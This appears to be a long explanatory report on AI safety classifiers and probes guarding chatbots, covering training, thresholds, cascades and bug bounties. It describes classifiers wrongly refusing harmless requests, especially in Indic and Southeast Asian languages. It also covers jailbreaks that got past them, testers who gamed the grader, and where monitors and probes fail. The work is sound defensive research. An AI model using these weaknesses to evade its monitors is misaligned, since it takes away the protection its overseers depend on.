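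Astroware argues that the true miss rate is lower because the test sets contain mistakes. It reviewed 1,420 apparent errors and attributed 51.5% of them to wrong labels in the tests. One test counted "Tell me a joke about men" as harmful. With the labels corrected, the smaller model's miss rate fell to 3.1%. Many of the corrections look sensible, but Astroware judged them against its own constitution, so the lower figure partly measures agreement with those rules. By contrast, Astroware accepted 97% of the false positives as real errors or left them unresolved.

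The classifiers are much less reliable in some other languages. On PolyGuardPrompts, a test in 17 languages, the smaller model scored 86.1, slightly below a competitor with 7 billion parameters. The test is partly a translation of the WildGuard collection, which also supplied 49,550 of the prompts that Astroware used as style models, though Astroware says the test shares no English source material with its training data. On Astroware's own multilingual test, the smaller model flagged 68.5% of harmless prompts in Indic languages and 62.7% in Southeast Asian ones, so a chatbot that blocked every flagged request would refuse most harmless requests in those languages.

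### Input, output or the whole exchange

A classifier on the input can stop a dangerous request before the main model does any computation on it, but it has to predict what the answer would contain. Anthropic trains its input classifier to take a request placed inside a set of instructions and predict whether the next words should declare the request harmful.

A classifier on the output judges what the main model actually writes. Waiting for the complete answer would delay every user, so Anthropic's version updates its estimate of harm after each token. During training, the classifier compares every one of these estimates with one label for the whole answer, y, which is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't. The training process then tries to make this quantity as small as possible:

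Loss = λ × (error in predicting the text) + sum over all tokens t of (penalty for the gap between p_t and y)

Here p_t is the estimate after token t. The penalty, called binary cross-entropy, grows steeply when the classifier is confident and wrong. The text-prediction term preserves the classifier's general language ability, and λ sets that term's weight.

The estimate also has to reflect how the developer uses the classifier. A single score above the threshold stops the answer for good, so the highest score so far matters more than the latest one. But if Anthropic trained only on the highest score, just one token in each answer would affect the learning, which can make training unstable. Sharma and colleagues therefore move gradually from one to the other:

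p_t = (1 − ω) × s_t + ω × max(s_1, …, s_t)

In this formula, s_t is the raw score at token t. The weight ω starts at 0, so the classifier first learns from every token. It rises to 1 by three-quarters of the way through training. From then on, a high score early in a harmless answer counts against the classifier even if later scores are low, as it would in use.

An output classifier may still stop an answer only after the user has seen harmful text. To measure how often this happens, the researchers took 10,000 answers to attempted jailbreaks, of which the system blocked 96.7%. They shortened each answer blocked by the output classifier to the part the user would have seen before the classifier stopped it, and had a language model check that part for harm. The model judged it harmful in 117 cases, or 1.17% of all attempts. This figure depends on how well the model could recognise harmful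 fragments.

Separate checks on the input and the output miss harm that is visible only when both are read together. The exchange classifier of Cunningham and colleagues first checks the request alone, then checks the answer together with the request, in small batches as the main model writes it. They found that their standard input classifier already did this well, so they used it without special training. Red-teamers found serious weaknesses less than half as often per attempt as they had with the earlier pair of separate input and output classifiers.

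The earlier pair used a classifier built from Claude Haiku 3.5 to read the input and a smaller model to read the output. The exchange classifier uses a Haiku-sized model for both, which raises the cost of running the classifiers, not the whole chatbot, by about 50%. It can store its work on the request and reuse it for each batch, which keeps the cost from rising further. Anthropic later reduced the cost sharply with cascades and probes.

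### What goes wrong in training

A gap in the rules tends to produce a cluster of errors on one subject, which an overall average can hide. *Poly-Guard* (2025), which tested many classifiers against the published policies of online platforms, found large differences between risk categories and interpreted them as a sign that some risks were missing or rare in the training data. A developer can look for such gaps by testing each category separately. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), which describes another small classifier, reports that three of its test categories, including extremism and military conflict, had no matching category in training.

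Gaps in the harmless rules are easier to notice than gaps in the harmful ones. Users complain when the classifier blocks harmless requests, and the blocks appear in the logs, but nobody complains when a dangerous request succeeds. In early experiments, Sharma and colleagues reduced false positives by adding to the harmless rules the subjects that one version of a classifier flagged too often, then generating new examples and retraining it.

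Synthetic data is also often tidier and more explicit than the writing of real users, who send fragments, misspell words and leave things out. A classifier may therefore score well on synthetic tests but badly on real traffic. To reduce the difference, *HaloGuard 1.0* copies the length, tone and vocabulary of real prompts. It also corrects for language models' tendency to write more than the developer asks for.

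The safest way to find this problem is to test the classifier on real conversations. *Backprompting* (2025) used 5,000 samples from a company's live system to test classifiers that detect health advice in a chatbot's answers. A classifier trained on academic datasets misclassified 3.88% of the samples, while one trained only on synthetic text designed to resemble real chatbot answers misclassified 2.46%. Synthetic data can therefore be closer to real use than text collected for another purpose. But health advice was so rare in the sample that these error rates mostly measure false positives rather than missed cases.

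Unbalanced data can teach a classifier a false pattern even when every label is correct. In an early version of HaloGuard, Astroware translated only the harmful examples into other languages. The classifier learned that non-Latin writing was suspicious, and it confidently flagged the Chinese sentence for "the weather is nice today". Astroware found the mistake by testing ordinary sentences in other languages, then translated the harmless counterparts too. The high error rates in Indic and Southeast Asian languages show that this only partly solved the problem.

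Label errors are hard to find because a test set may contain the same mistakes as the training data. During translation for HaloGuard, one model refused in Swahili, and a filter that looked only for English refusals let the refusal into the data as a harmless request. Astroware replaced the filter with one that compares meaning across languages. Automatic checks can also reject good data. In a small trial in Amharic, the model that checked translations of harmful prompts rejected 29 out of 30, although a manual review found the translations accurate. Astroware turned this check off for Amharic and some other languages because it would have removed most of the good examples.

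Developers can find many label errors by examining cases where a classifier confidently disagrees with the label. In HaloGuard's pipeline, a stronger model also has to justify each label, and examples whose labels it cannot justify go to review. More precise rules prevent some errors. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) proposes much more detailed definitions for each category, written specifically to produce accurate labels. After correcting the labels, the developer has to retrain the classifier, because it learned from the old ones.

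If a new kind of harm fits none of the classifier's categories, the logs are little help, because the classifier is unlikely to flag the relevant conversations. The developer is more likely to learn of the problem from outside researchers, victims or an investigation into an account. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) found this weakness in image classifiers, which are poor at recognising harms outside their training categories.

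Adding a rule and retraining the classifier helps mainly with the subject of that rule, so a developer shouldn't expect a rule about one kind of attack to make the classifier much better at recognising another. *UniGuard* (2026) describes a small classifier that was trained on extra examples based on written policies. Its score rose from 64.78 to 70.26 on a test of similar policies but barely improved on two other tests.

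*SingGuard* (2026) tries to avoid the delay of retraining by having its classifier read the current rules each time it judges a request. An operator can add a rule for a new harm and use it immediately, which could be valuable in the first days after someone discovers a new kind of misuse. But the classifier may apply a new rule badly, and *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* notes a serious shortage of tests for this. For severe harms, a developer would probably still want to generate examples, retrain and test the classifier before relying on it.

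Retraining can also create new weaknesses. A classifier may improve on average but get worse at recognising one type of jailbreak, so Sharma and colleagues recommend repeating tests for known weaknesses after each change. Astroware retrains its HaloGuard classifier every week. Outside participants spend four days trying to get harmful requests past it, and Astroware spends the next three training it on the successful attempts. As of July 2026, Astroware had not published figures on how much the classifier improves each week.

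## Setting thresholds and keeping the cost down

A trained classifier produces a score, and the developer has to choose the threshold at which the system acts. Lowering the threshold catches more dangerous exchanges but also flags more harmless ones.

Kramár and colleagues faced this trade-off with their probes for detecting cyberattack requests to Gemini. They assigned a penalty to each kind of error and picked the threshold with the lowest total penalty. At first a missed attack counted 1 and a false alarm on ordinary traffic counted 50. The probes then missed so many attacks that the researchers raised the penalty for a miss to 5. With this change, the design they eventually selected missed 8.6% of short attacks, down from 16.7%, but its false alarms on ordinary short prompts rose from 0.2% to 0.7%. The researchers also used a language model as the classifier and tried nine versions of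 its instructions. Some versions caught more attacks and others raised fewer false alarms, but none beat the original on both.

Anthropic sets its classifier thresholds by first choosing how many false alarms it can accept. Cunningham and colleagues ran their classifiers on WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and set the thresholds to refuse 0.1% of them. On Anthropic's own traffic, three systems calibrated this way refused between 0.036% and 0.073%. The refusal rate could also be higher than planned if real traffic differs from the test conversations, so the developer has to measure it again after deployment.

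### Why most flags are wrong

Here is an example with invented numbers. A developer handles 10 million exchanges a day, of which 50 are dangerous. Its classifier catches 90% of the dangerous ones, which is 45, and flags 5,000 exchanges in all. The other 4,955 flags are false alarms, so the share of flags that are right is:

45 / 5,000 = 0.9%

Most of this classifier's flags are wrong, even though it flags only about one harmless exchange in 2,000, because harmless exchanges outnumber dangerous ones by 200,000 to one. For half of its flags to be right while it still catches the same 45 dangerous exchanges, it could flag only one harmless exchange in about 222,000.

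A flag is still informative, because it raises the chance that an exchange is dangerous from one in 200,000 to about one in 111. That easily justifies a second check. It may justify a block if the possible harm is severe, since the user loses only one answer if the block is a mistake. It doesn't justify a ban, because if every flagged exchange came from a different person, banning them all would remove about 110 innocent users for each dangerous one.

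Suppose a second check keeps 90% of the correct flags and only 1% of the false alarms. About 41 dangerous and 50 harmless exchanges remain, so nearly half of the remaining flags are correct. People could read those roughly 90 exchanges in a day, whereas reading all 5,000 at five minutes each would take more than 400 hours. A real second check will do worse if it tends to make the same mistakes as the first. Investigators can also check whether an account has been flagged repeatedly, which is much stronger evidence than a single flag.

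The 90% catch rate can also exaggerate how much harm the classifier prevents. If the main model would have refused 30 of the 45 dangerous requests anyway, the classifier made a difference in only 15 cases. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, tested seven monitors on 647 harmful requests to an open model, with each monitor set to flag 1% of harmless chats. Four of the monitors read text and three read the model's activations. Every monitor had a higher catch rate on requests the model refused than on requests it answered, by a factor of 1.1 to 6.4. Karne studied general harms and openly available monitors, so the factors may be quite different for a classifier trained on one narrow field. But a developer who reports only the overall catch rate leaves out the most important figure, which is the catch rate on requests the model would have answered.

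### The arithmetic of a cascade

The second check also saves money, because the developer can run its expensive classifier on only a small share of the traffic. In work presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, Cunningham and colleagues built their first cascade from two text classifiers. The second was a fine-tuned version of Claude Haiku 4.5, and the first was an internal model about one third of its size and cost. They set the first classifier's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of the attacks in Anthropic's internal red-teaming data, which sent about 10% of traffic to the second classifier. A developer could not refuse that much traffic, so the first classifier's flags only trigger the second check.

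If the second classifier costs 1 unit per exchange, the average cost of the cascade is:

1/3 + (0.10 × 1) ≈ 0.43 units

The cascade therefore costs less than half as much as running the larger classifier on everything. Newer models and more efficient software also reduced the cost. The whole system cost 5.4 times less than the earlier exchange classifier, and the new second-stage classifier would have been three times cheaper even without a cascade.

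About 77% of the cascade's cost is in the first stage, because 0.33 of the 0.43 units go on checking every exchange. Escalating fewer exchanges would therefore save little. Halving the escalated share to 5% would save only 0.05 units. The larger saving comes from making the first stage cheaper, and an activation probe is nearly free. In the final system the probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, so the cost became:

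0 + (0.055 × 1) = 0.055 units

This is about one eighth of 0.43, which matches the saving Cunningham and colleagues report. Almost all of the remaining cost comes from the second stage, so each false alarm by the probe now adds directly to the total.

A cascade also has a weakness that a single classifier doesn't. If the first stage gives a dangerous exchange a low score, the second stage never checks it. If the first stage catches 95% of dangerous exchanges and the second catches 95% of those it receives, the whole system catches about 90%. The first stage therefore needs to miss few dangerous exchanges, even if that means raising many false alarms.

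Cunningham and colleagues note that OpenAI has used a different kind of first stage. Its fast classifier identifies the topic, such as biology, and a second classifier that uses more compute then checks only conversations on that topic. Anthropic's first stage screens for signs of an attempted jailbreak. A topic filter is probably easier to build, and an attacker finds it harder to hide a request's subject than its purpose. But a topic filter also sends harmless conversations, such as biology students' homework questions, to the second stage, which takes a lot of compute if many users ask about biology.

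### How a probe scores text as the model writes

A language model processes each token through a series of layers, and each layer produces a long list of activations. The probe multiplies every activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. In symbols, the raw score z_t and the estimated probability of harm p_t at token t are:

z_t = W · ψ_t + b

p_t = σ(z_t)

Here ψ_t is the list of activations at that token, W is the list of weights, and b is a constant. The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability. A raw score of 0 becomes 50%, a large positive score becomes nearly 100%, and a large negative score becomes nearly 0%. Training adjusts only W and b, so the main model stays the same.

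Cunningham and colleagues use the open Gemma 3 models to illustrate how little computation this takes. They count 46 layers with 4,096 activations each in the 27-billion-parameter model. One multiplication and one addition per activation come to about 377,000 operations per token. A separate text classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

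This simple formula works badly on its own when the system has to judge an answer before it is complete. One difficulty is that a single odd token can get a very high score, and one high score is enough to stop an answer. During training, the researchers therefore average the raw scores over the latest M tokens:

average score at t = (z_t + z_(t−1) + … + z_(t−M+1)) / M

They used a window of M = 16 tokens. If 15 tokens each score −2 and one scores 8, the high-scoring token alone would give a probability of harm above 99.9%, but the average of all 16 is about −1.4, which gives about 20%. In harmful text, many neighbouring tokens should score high, so the average stays high. Windows much shorter or longer than 16 tokens worked less well. In use, Anthropic replaces the window with a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because this requires storing only one number between tokens.

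The other difficulty comes from training with a single label for the whole exchange. Imagine two answers that open with the same harmless introduction to chemistry. One continues with dangerous instructions and the other doesn't. The introduction counts as harmful in the first example and harmless in the second, so with ordinary training the probe does best by guessing 50% all the way through it. Anthropic avoids this by giving tokens different weights in the training loss:

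Loss = sum over tokens t of w_t × (penalty for the gap between p_t and y)

w_t = exp(a_t / τ) / (sum of exp(a / τ) over all tokens)

As before, y is the label (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless), a_t is the average score at token t, and p_t is now the probability computed from that average. The setting τ controls how strongly the weights favour high scores. At Anthropic's setting of τ = 1, a token with an average score of 3 counts about 400 times as much as one with a score of −3. In a harmful exchange, the probe is therefore barely penalised for giving the introduction a low score, and can raise the score when the dangerous part begins. In a harmless exchange, a confident false alarm gets most of the weight, so training corrects it strongly.

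Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from people who had tried to get weapons information out of the model and whose attempts had never been used to train classifiers. Averaging and weighting each reduced the share of successful attacks, and the two worked best together. They also did better than the training method of the 2025 output classifier. About 1.4% of the attacks got through when the probe used every layer, and more got through when it used fewer.

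At the same refusal rate on WildChat, the probe did better than the smaller text classifier and almost as well as the one built from Haiku 4.5, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests. That would be a serious problem in a classifier that blocks users directly, but it matters much less in a first stage whose flags only lead to another check.

### Why two kinds of classifier can be better than one

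When the probe escalates an exchange, Anthropic's system doesn't discard the probe's score. It combines it with the text classifier's score:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Averaging helps when two classifiers make different mistakes. Suppose the threshold is 0 and a dangerous exchange scores −1 on the probe and 3 on the text classifier. The probe alone would miss it, but the combined score is 0.8, so the system stops the answer. If both classifiers scored it −1, the combined score would also be −1 and the system would miss it.

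Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe and the Haiku-based classifier ranked the attacks in their test set less similarly than the two text classifiers did, even though all three had been trained on the same kind of data. A plausible reason is that the text classifiers are separate models that process the text from scratch, while the probe uses the guarded model's internal representation of the exchange. Combining the probe with the Haiku-based classifier greatly reduced successful attacks compared with either alone, whereas combining the two text classifiers helped only modestly. The researchers chose the combination weights on the same data they used to measure the result. This makes the combination look better than it is, but probably only slightly, since equal weights did nearly as well.

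Anthropic also argues that probes are harder to fool, because a model's internal activations are harder for an attacker to manipulate than what it writes. But in Karne's study, the probes had the same weakness as the text classifiers, and had it more severely than most of them. Karne also tried all 21 pairs of the seven monitors, holding each pair to the same 1% limit on false alarms as a single monitor. Flagging a request whenever either monitor flagged it never beat the best single monitor, and averaging the two scores beat it for only one pair.

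The two studies don't directly contradict each other. Anthropic trained its probe and its text classifier for the same narrow task and found them similarly strong. Karne combined general-purpose monitors of very unequal quality, and averaging a good monitor with a poor one can easily give worse results than using the good one alone. Even so, adding a second monitor doesn't necessarily improve protection. The fair comparison is with the first monitor at a lower threshold, which also catches more attacks but raises more false alarms. In Karne's test, the best pair, with a separate threshold for each monitor, let through 108 of 344 requests that the model would answer, while the best single monitor let through 153. But the pair also flagged 1.8% of harmless chats, and the single monitor would have let through 116 requests if its threshold had been set to flag the same share.

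Better training helped more than stacking. Karne retrained one text classifier on several phrasings of each request, and it then caught 89% of the requests that the model would answer, up from 24%. The retrained classifier also flagged more harmless text, and further training only partly reversed that increase.

### Refusals and costs on live traffic

Anthropic tried the final system in a shadow run from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. In a shadow run, the classifiers score real traffic but their verdicts don't affect users. The system would have refused 0.05% of queries to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Cunningham and colleagues compare it with three earlier designs:

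| System | Computing cost of the classifiers (first row = 100) | Share of live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and text classifier together | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The final system added roughly 1% more computation on Claude Opus 4.0 traffic, down from 23.7% for the 2025 system. Red-teamers also found serious weaknesses least often in the final system.

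The improvement in refusals is less clear. Anthropic describes an 87% drop, from 0.38% in the 2025 paper to 0.05%. The older figure was an increase of about 19 refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and it came from classifiers for chemical weapons alone. When Anthropic extended the older design to a wider range of weapons and measured it on live traffic, it refused 0.073% of queries. Compared with that rate, the drop is about 32%. The final system also refuses more than the two designs just before it. One of them refused 0.036%, and at 10 million queries a day, the increase to 0.050% adds 1,400 refusals a day. Some of these differences may come from changes in the traffic or the guarded model, since Anthropic did not run all four systems on the same queries.

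The 0.05% figure is the share of all queries that were flagged, and neither account of the system reports how many of the flags were correct. If dangerous requests are as rare as in the invented example, nearly all the flags are false alarms, so the refusal rate and the false-positive rate are nearly equal.

These numbers are also for the rules about weapons in early 2026. Fable 5 launched that June with much broader rules, which probably led to a flag rate well above 0.05%. A cheap cascade lets the developer afford such rules, but its mistakes still affect users.

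### Google's probes and very long prompts

Kramár and colleagues trained their probes on activations from one middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash, using only 3,175 examples, nearly all of them short. Gemini can accept about a million tokens at once, enough for several large codebases. In tests, probes that worked on short prompts often failed on very long ones.

The simplest probe scores every token and takes the average. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, 100 suspicious ones hardly change that average. This probe missed 99% of long attacks. An attention probe, which learns to give some tokens more weight than others, still missed 88%.

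The researchers then tried a design called MultiMax, which uses only the highest-scoring tokens. It missed only 0.4% of long attacks. But a harmless prompt with hundreds of thousands of tokens is likely to contain at least one that scores high by accident, and MultiMax flagged 7.8% of long harmless prompts.

The design they selected is a compromise between averaging and taking the maximum. It moves a window of ten tokens along the prompt, computes a weighted average inside each window, and keeps the highest one:

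score = highest value, over all windows, of (sum of α_j × v_j) / (sum of α_j)

Here v_j is the score of token j, and α_j is the learned weight for how much that token counts. The full probe uses ten separate sets of learned weights. A short suspicious passage can now raise the score however long the rest of the prompt is, but one odd token usually cannot. Anthropic's average over 16 tokens prevents accidental spikes in much the same way.

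Google also used AlphaEvolve to search for designs automatically. In AlphaEvolve, a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and builds on the versions that score best. It tried about 2,500 designs and independently found some similar to MultiMax. The table compares the main results. The overall error is a weighted average of nine error rates, in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack.

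| Classifier | Long harmless prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 6.18% |
| MultiMax | 7.8% | 15.3% | 0.4% | 5.35% |
| Attention probe | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 3.53% |
| Selected design with windows | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 2.64% |
| AlphaEvolve design | 1.7% | 9.7% | 4.8% | 2.53% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.2% | 9.4% | 1.3% | 2.38% |
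| Gemini 2.5 Pro as classifier | 0.2% | 16.0% | 13.4% | 2.21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 2.04% |

Training an attention probe on long prompts also solved the problem, but it cost 22 times as much because the activations for such prompts don't fit into the training hardware's memory. The new designs came close without any long training examples. In Kramár and colleagues' results, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro outperformed every probe, although they write at one point that one of their probes beat all the language models they tested. The probes' advantage is that they cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. The results are too uncertain to establish which of the best probes is better.

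A probe's design affected its error much more than its random starting point did. The researchers trained 100 copies of each probe from different starting points and kept the one that did best on separate validation data. Choosing the best copy usually lowered the overall error by less than one percentage point, while typical copies of the best and simplest designs differed by about four points.

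Long prompts were only one way the tests differed from the training data. The selected probe missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns of conversation, probably because the training set contained just 41 examples of them. It missed 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten to get past it. It also flagged 6.7% of harmless security questions that resemble attacks, though Flash flagged 14.1%. The new design solved the length problem but left most of the others, so a developer would also need more varied training data.

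### A cascade with two thresholds

Google's cascade leaves more decisions to the probe than Anthropic's does. The system lets a request through if the probe's score is below a lower threshold, and flags it without another check if the score is above an upper one. A language model decides only the uncertain cases in between.

To choose the two thresholds, the researchers start by assuming that the language model judges every request. They then reassign requests to the probe from both ends of the scale, always taking the step that adds the least error for each language-model call avoided. Some steps reduce the error, because the probe correctly classifies some requests that the language model gets wrong.

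With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the second stage, the cascade had a lower error than Flash alone at about one fiftieth of the cost. The error ranges overlap, so the saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy. Kramár and colleagues give the share of requests passed to Flash as 8% in one place and about 3% in another. The more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro gave worse results as the second stage at every level of cost. A larger model is not always a better second stage, so developers have to test the combination they plan to use.

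Google's study gives no refusal rate, catch rate or cost for the probes that Google now runs on public versions of Gemini. It has more detail on where probes fail, but Anthropic's shadow run is better evidence of how often such a system interrupts ordinary users.

Later research has looked for ways to make probes generalise better without using more compute. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) describes a probe that adds 29 tokens after the user's message, asking the model to classify it as malicious or benign, and then reads the activations at the end of the added text. The system reuses the model's computation on the message, so it needs about as much compute as an ordinary probe. The added text consistently improved detection on prompt datasets the probe had not been trained on. Even a question with meaningless category names helped the probe rank malicious requests above harmless ones.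 On some models, naming the real categories also helped it catch more attacks at a low false-positive rate. A developer with millions of harmless users has to set the threshold to keep that rate low. These results all come from benchmarks, so it is still unknown how well the method would work on live traffic.

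## Testing classifiers against people who try to break them

A prepared set of attacks cannot adapt as a person can, so developers pay outsiders to attack their safeguards, and some also let government testers try. These exercises provide the best public evidence of how robust the classifiers are. But serious failures are so rare that a whole campaign may find only one or two, which makes it hard to tell whether a system with fewer failures is more robust or just had better luck.

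### How a test is set up

The developer first picks target questions that represent the help an attacker would need. In their 2025 test, Sharma and colleagues used ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, all safe to show to testers. The choice of questions strongly affects the result, and the same classifiers would have looked much weaker if all the questions had been easy. More than 30 of the testers' reports contained a sufficiently detailed answer to the easiest question, but only four contained one to the hardest.

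Anthropic recruited its testers through a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reporting security flaws. It received 800 applications and invited 405 people, based on their experience, available time and ethical judgement. It counted 183 as active because they sent at least 15 requests and triggered at least three blocks. Anthropic described the system's design to the testers and offered up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many questions the jailbreak answered.

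Someone then has to decide whether an answer is detailed enough to count as harmful, and Anthropic gives this job to a language model. It first puts each target question to a helpful-only model without safeguards. A language model turns those answers into a rubric, a list of the key details they contain. The grader counts how many of these details appear in the tester's answer and compares the total with what the unprotected model usually gets:

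relative score = points for the tester's answer / average points for the unprotected model's answers

In the 2025 bounty, a tester's answer needed a relative score of at least 0.5, meaning half the points that the unprotected model's answers earned on average. If that average was 8 points, the tester's answer needed 4.

This kind of grading sometimes gives answers too much credit and sometimes too little. Many of the best-scoring answers in the bounty were long and full of loosely related technical detail, which earned points without helping an attacker much. Sharma and colleagues concluded that the testers had mostly exploited the grader instead of beating the classifiers. In a later public test, Anthropic found that the grader, a version of Claude, had refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and 10% for one question, though regrading would have changed the result for only 0.26% of all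 submissions. The rubric is also based on a model's answers rather than laboratory work, so if the unprotected model gets a step wrong, a jailbroken answer with the same error still earns the point.

Finally, the developer has to define a successful attack. In 2025 Anthropic was looking for a universal jailbreak, so a tester had to get answers to all ten questions with one strategy. Willison found this goal disappointing, because a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still have revealed worrying gaps. His objection is strongest for harms that need only one good answer. Cunningham and colleagues later added a looser measure alongside the strict one. They count a high-risk vulnerability whenever one attack gets answers to at least six of eight questions with at least half of the unprotected model's score.

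### Why old attacks are too easy

Rerunning saved attacks after each change to a classifier is an easy way to catch old weaknesses that have come back, but the classifier will do better on those attacks than it would against a person trying to break it.

Sharma and colleagues reran a random tenth of the requests from their bounty on several versions of the system. About 16% succeeded against a model with no safety training and 14% against the ordinary model. With an input classifier the figure fell to 2%, and with both input and output classifiers it fell to 0.5%. The 16% is surprisingly low, since a model without safeguards should answer nearly everything. The researchers suspect that testers had changed the meaning of their questions so much to get past the classifiers that even a model without safeguards no longer gave the harmful answer. The requests were tailored to one particular system,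 and most had already failed in the bounty.

An improved version of the classifiers did even better on these requests and refused about 1.74% of ordinary traffic, compared with 44% for the original. But nobody had attacked the improved version directly, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that testers who did so might have found other weaknesses.

An average over many attempts also hides what matters to an attacker, who needs only one method that works and can then use it again. Suppose each new idea has a 1% chance of getting past a classifier. The chance that at least one of n ideas works is:

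1 − 0.99^n

If each new idea for an attack has an independent 1% chance of getting past a classifier, the chance that at least one works is 63% after 100 ideas and 95% after 300. Real ideas are not independent, because an attacker may learn from one failure and choose a better idea next, or may keep running into the same obstacle. Still, a classifier that blocks 99% of a fixed set of attacks may hold up for only a few days against a persistent person.

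Known jailbreaks are useful for comparing models. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, describes a test by 0DIN, a company that runs its own bug bounty for AI models. Of the jailbreaks 0DIN already knew, 130 worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The fall suggests progress against known techniques, but it doesn't show how long a new jailbreak would take to find. 0DIN also has a commercial interest in arguing that bounties are still necessary.

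### The 2025 bounty, automated test and public demonstration

The bounty tested a prototype that Anthropic had tuned for robustness. It refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, the company's chat service, which was too much for a commercial product. Testers spent an estimated 4,720 hours on it, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417 hours. Anthropic based the estimate on usage logs and calibrated it with the testers' own reports of their hours, so it may be too high.

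None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions, even when answers needed only half the detail of an unprotected model's. Nine reports answered more than six questions by that standard. When Sharma and colleagues required about the same detail as the unprotected model gave, no report answered more than five, though the most successful tester reached six by combining several reports.

The researchers used that best result to estimate what the safeguard might be worth against a long project. They assumed that an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step and otherwise gets partial information. If only detailed answers are of any use, the chance of getting through ten steps is:

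0.6^10 ≈ 0.6%

The calculation treats the steps as independent and equally hard, and Sharma and colleagues call their model illustrative. An attacker who fails at one step can also try again or find the missing information in a textbook.

Anthropic then built the classifiers that use less compute for chemical weapons, and they raised the share of automated jailbreak attempts refused from 14% to over 95%. The test used only prompts that worked on an unprotected helpful-only model, which avoids the problem with the recycled bounty requests. No single way of disguising a request got answers to all ten target questions, but 4.4% of the prompts succeeded, or about 440 in a set of 10,000.

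In February 2025, Anthropic gave the public a week to try to break a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The challenge had eight levels, each a question about chemical weapons. The 339 participants had more than 300,000 exchanges with the system and spent roughly 3,700 hours on it. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their methods to be a universal jailbreak and another to be borderline, and paid the four a total of $55,000.

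Anthropic points out that the demonstration was easier than a real attack in two ways. The grader told participants at once whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, while in normal operation it could investigate users who kept triggering them and fix any weakness it found. Both points are fair, and they mean the demonstration tested only the classifier, not the whole set of safeguards. Even so, members of the public found a universal jailbreak for a system built with the same technique as the prototype, within weeks of Anthropic being able to report that nobody had found one in the bounty.

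### Comparing four systems by their rare failures

Cunningham and colleagues ran further bounties on the four designs that led to Anthropic's production system. They compare the designs by high-risk vulnerabilities per query, because some designs received far more attacks than others. The first four columns of the table come from their paper. The last two add the rate per million queries and a 95% interval calculated from their counts.

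| System | Guarded model | Red-teaming queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Rate per million | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 10.0 to 32.0 |
| One exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 1.1 to 32.0 |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 2.9 to 20.5 |
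| Production system with probe | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.1 to 28.1 |

The intervals use the Poisson distribution, the standard description of rare events that happen independently. If a test of a given size would produce μ failures on average, the chance of seeing exactly k is:

P(k) = μ^k × e^(−μ) / k!

For the production system, k is 1. The upper limit is 5.57, the average number of failures at which a test would find one or none only 2.5% of the time. The lower limit is 0.025, the average at which a test would find at least one only 2.5% of the time. Dividing both limits by 0.198 million queries gives a range of 0.1 to 28.1 failures per million queries.

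All four intervals overlap, and a true rate of 15 per million, for example, would fit every result in the table. The ranking from worst to best is therefore only suggestive, even though it matches the order one would expect from the designs.

Overlapping intervals can hide a real difference, so a direct comparison of the oldest and newest systems is useful. They had 14 high-risk vulnerabilities between them. If they were equally hard to break, the newest would still have had at most one of the 14 about 15% of the time, because it received fewer queries. The evidence is somewhat stronger for reading the answer together with the request, a change that all three later systems share. Together they had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. If they were no harder to break than the oldest system, they would have done this well only about 4.5% of the time. That comparison groups the systems after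 the results were known, so it deserves less confidence than the percentage suggests.

The real uncertainty is also wider than the intervals, because the formula treats every query as an independent chance of failure. One skilled tester may send thousands of related queries and then report several successes. Whether such a person joins a particular bounty can affect the result more than the number of queries does.

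The bounties also had different terms. For the last two systems, Anthropic gave testers example questions with their rubrics, replaced four of the eight target questions and stopped charging queries against a limited credit. It raised the top reward to $35,000 and paid more for universal jailbreaks and less for narrower ones. The examples and the larger reward should have made success more likely. Free queries could have lowered the measured success rate, because testers who aren't using up credit will probably make more attempts for each success. The published figures don't show which effect was larger.

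The guarded models also differed. Cunningham and colleagues don't think this affects the first comparison much, because earlier work found that robustness depends mainly on the classifier. That is plausible, but the count would also be lower if a model refused more on its own or answered disguised questions less well.

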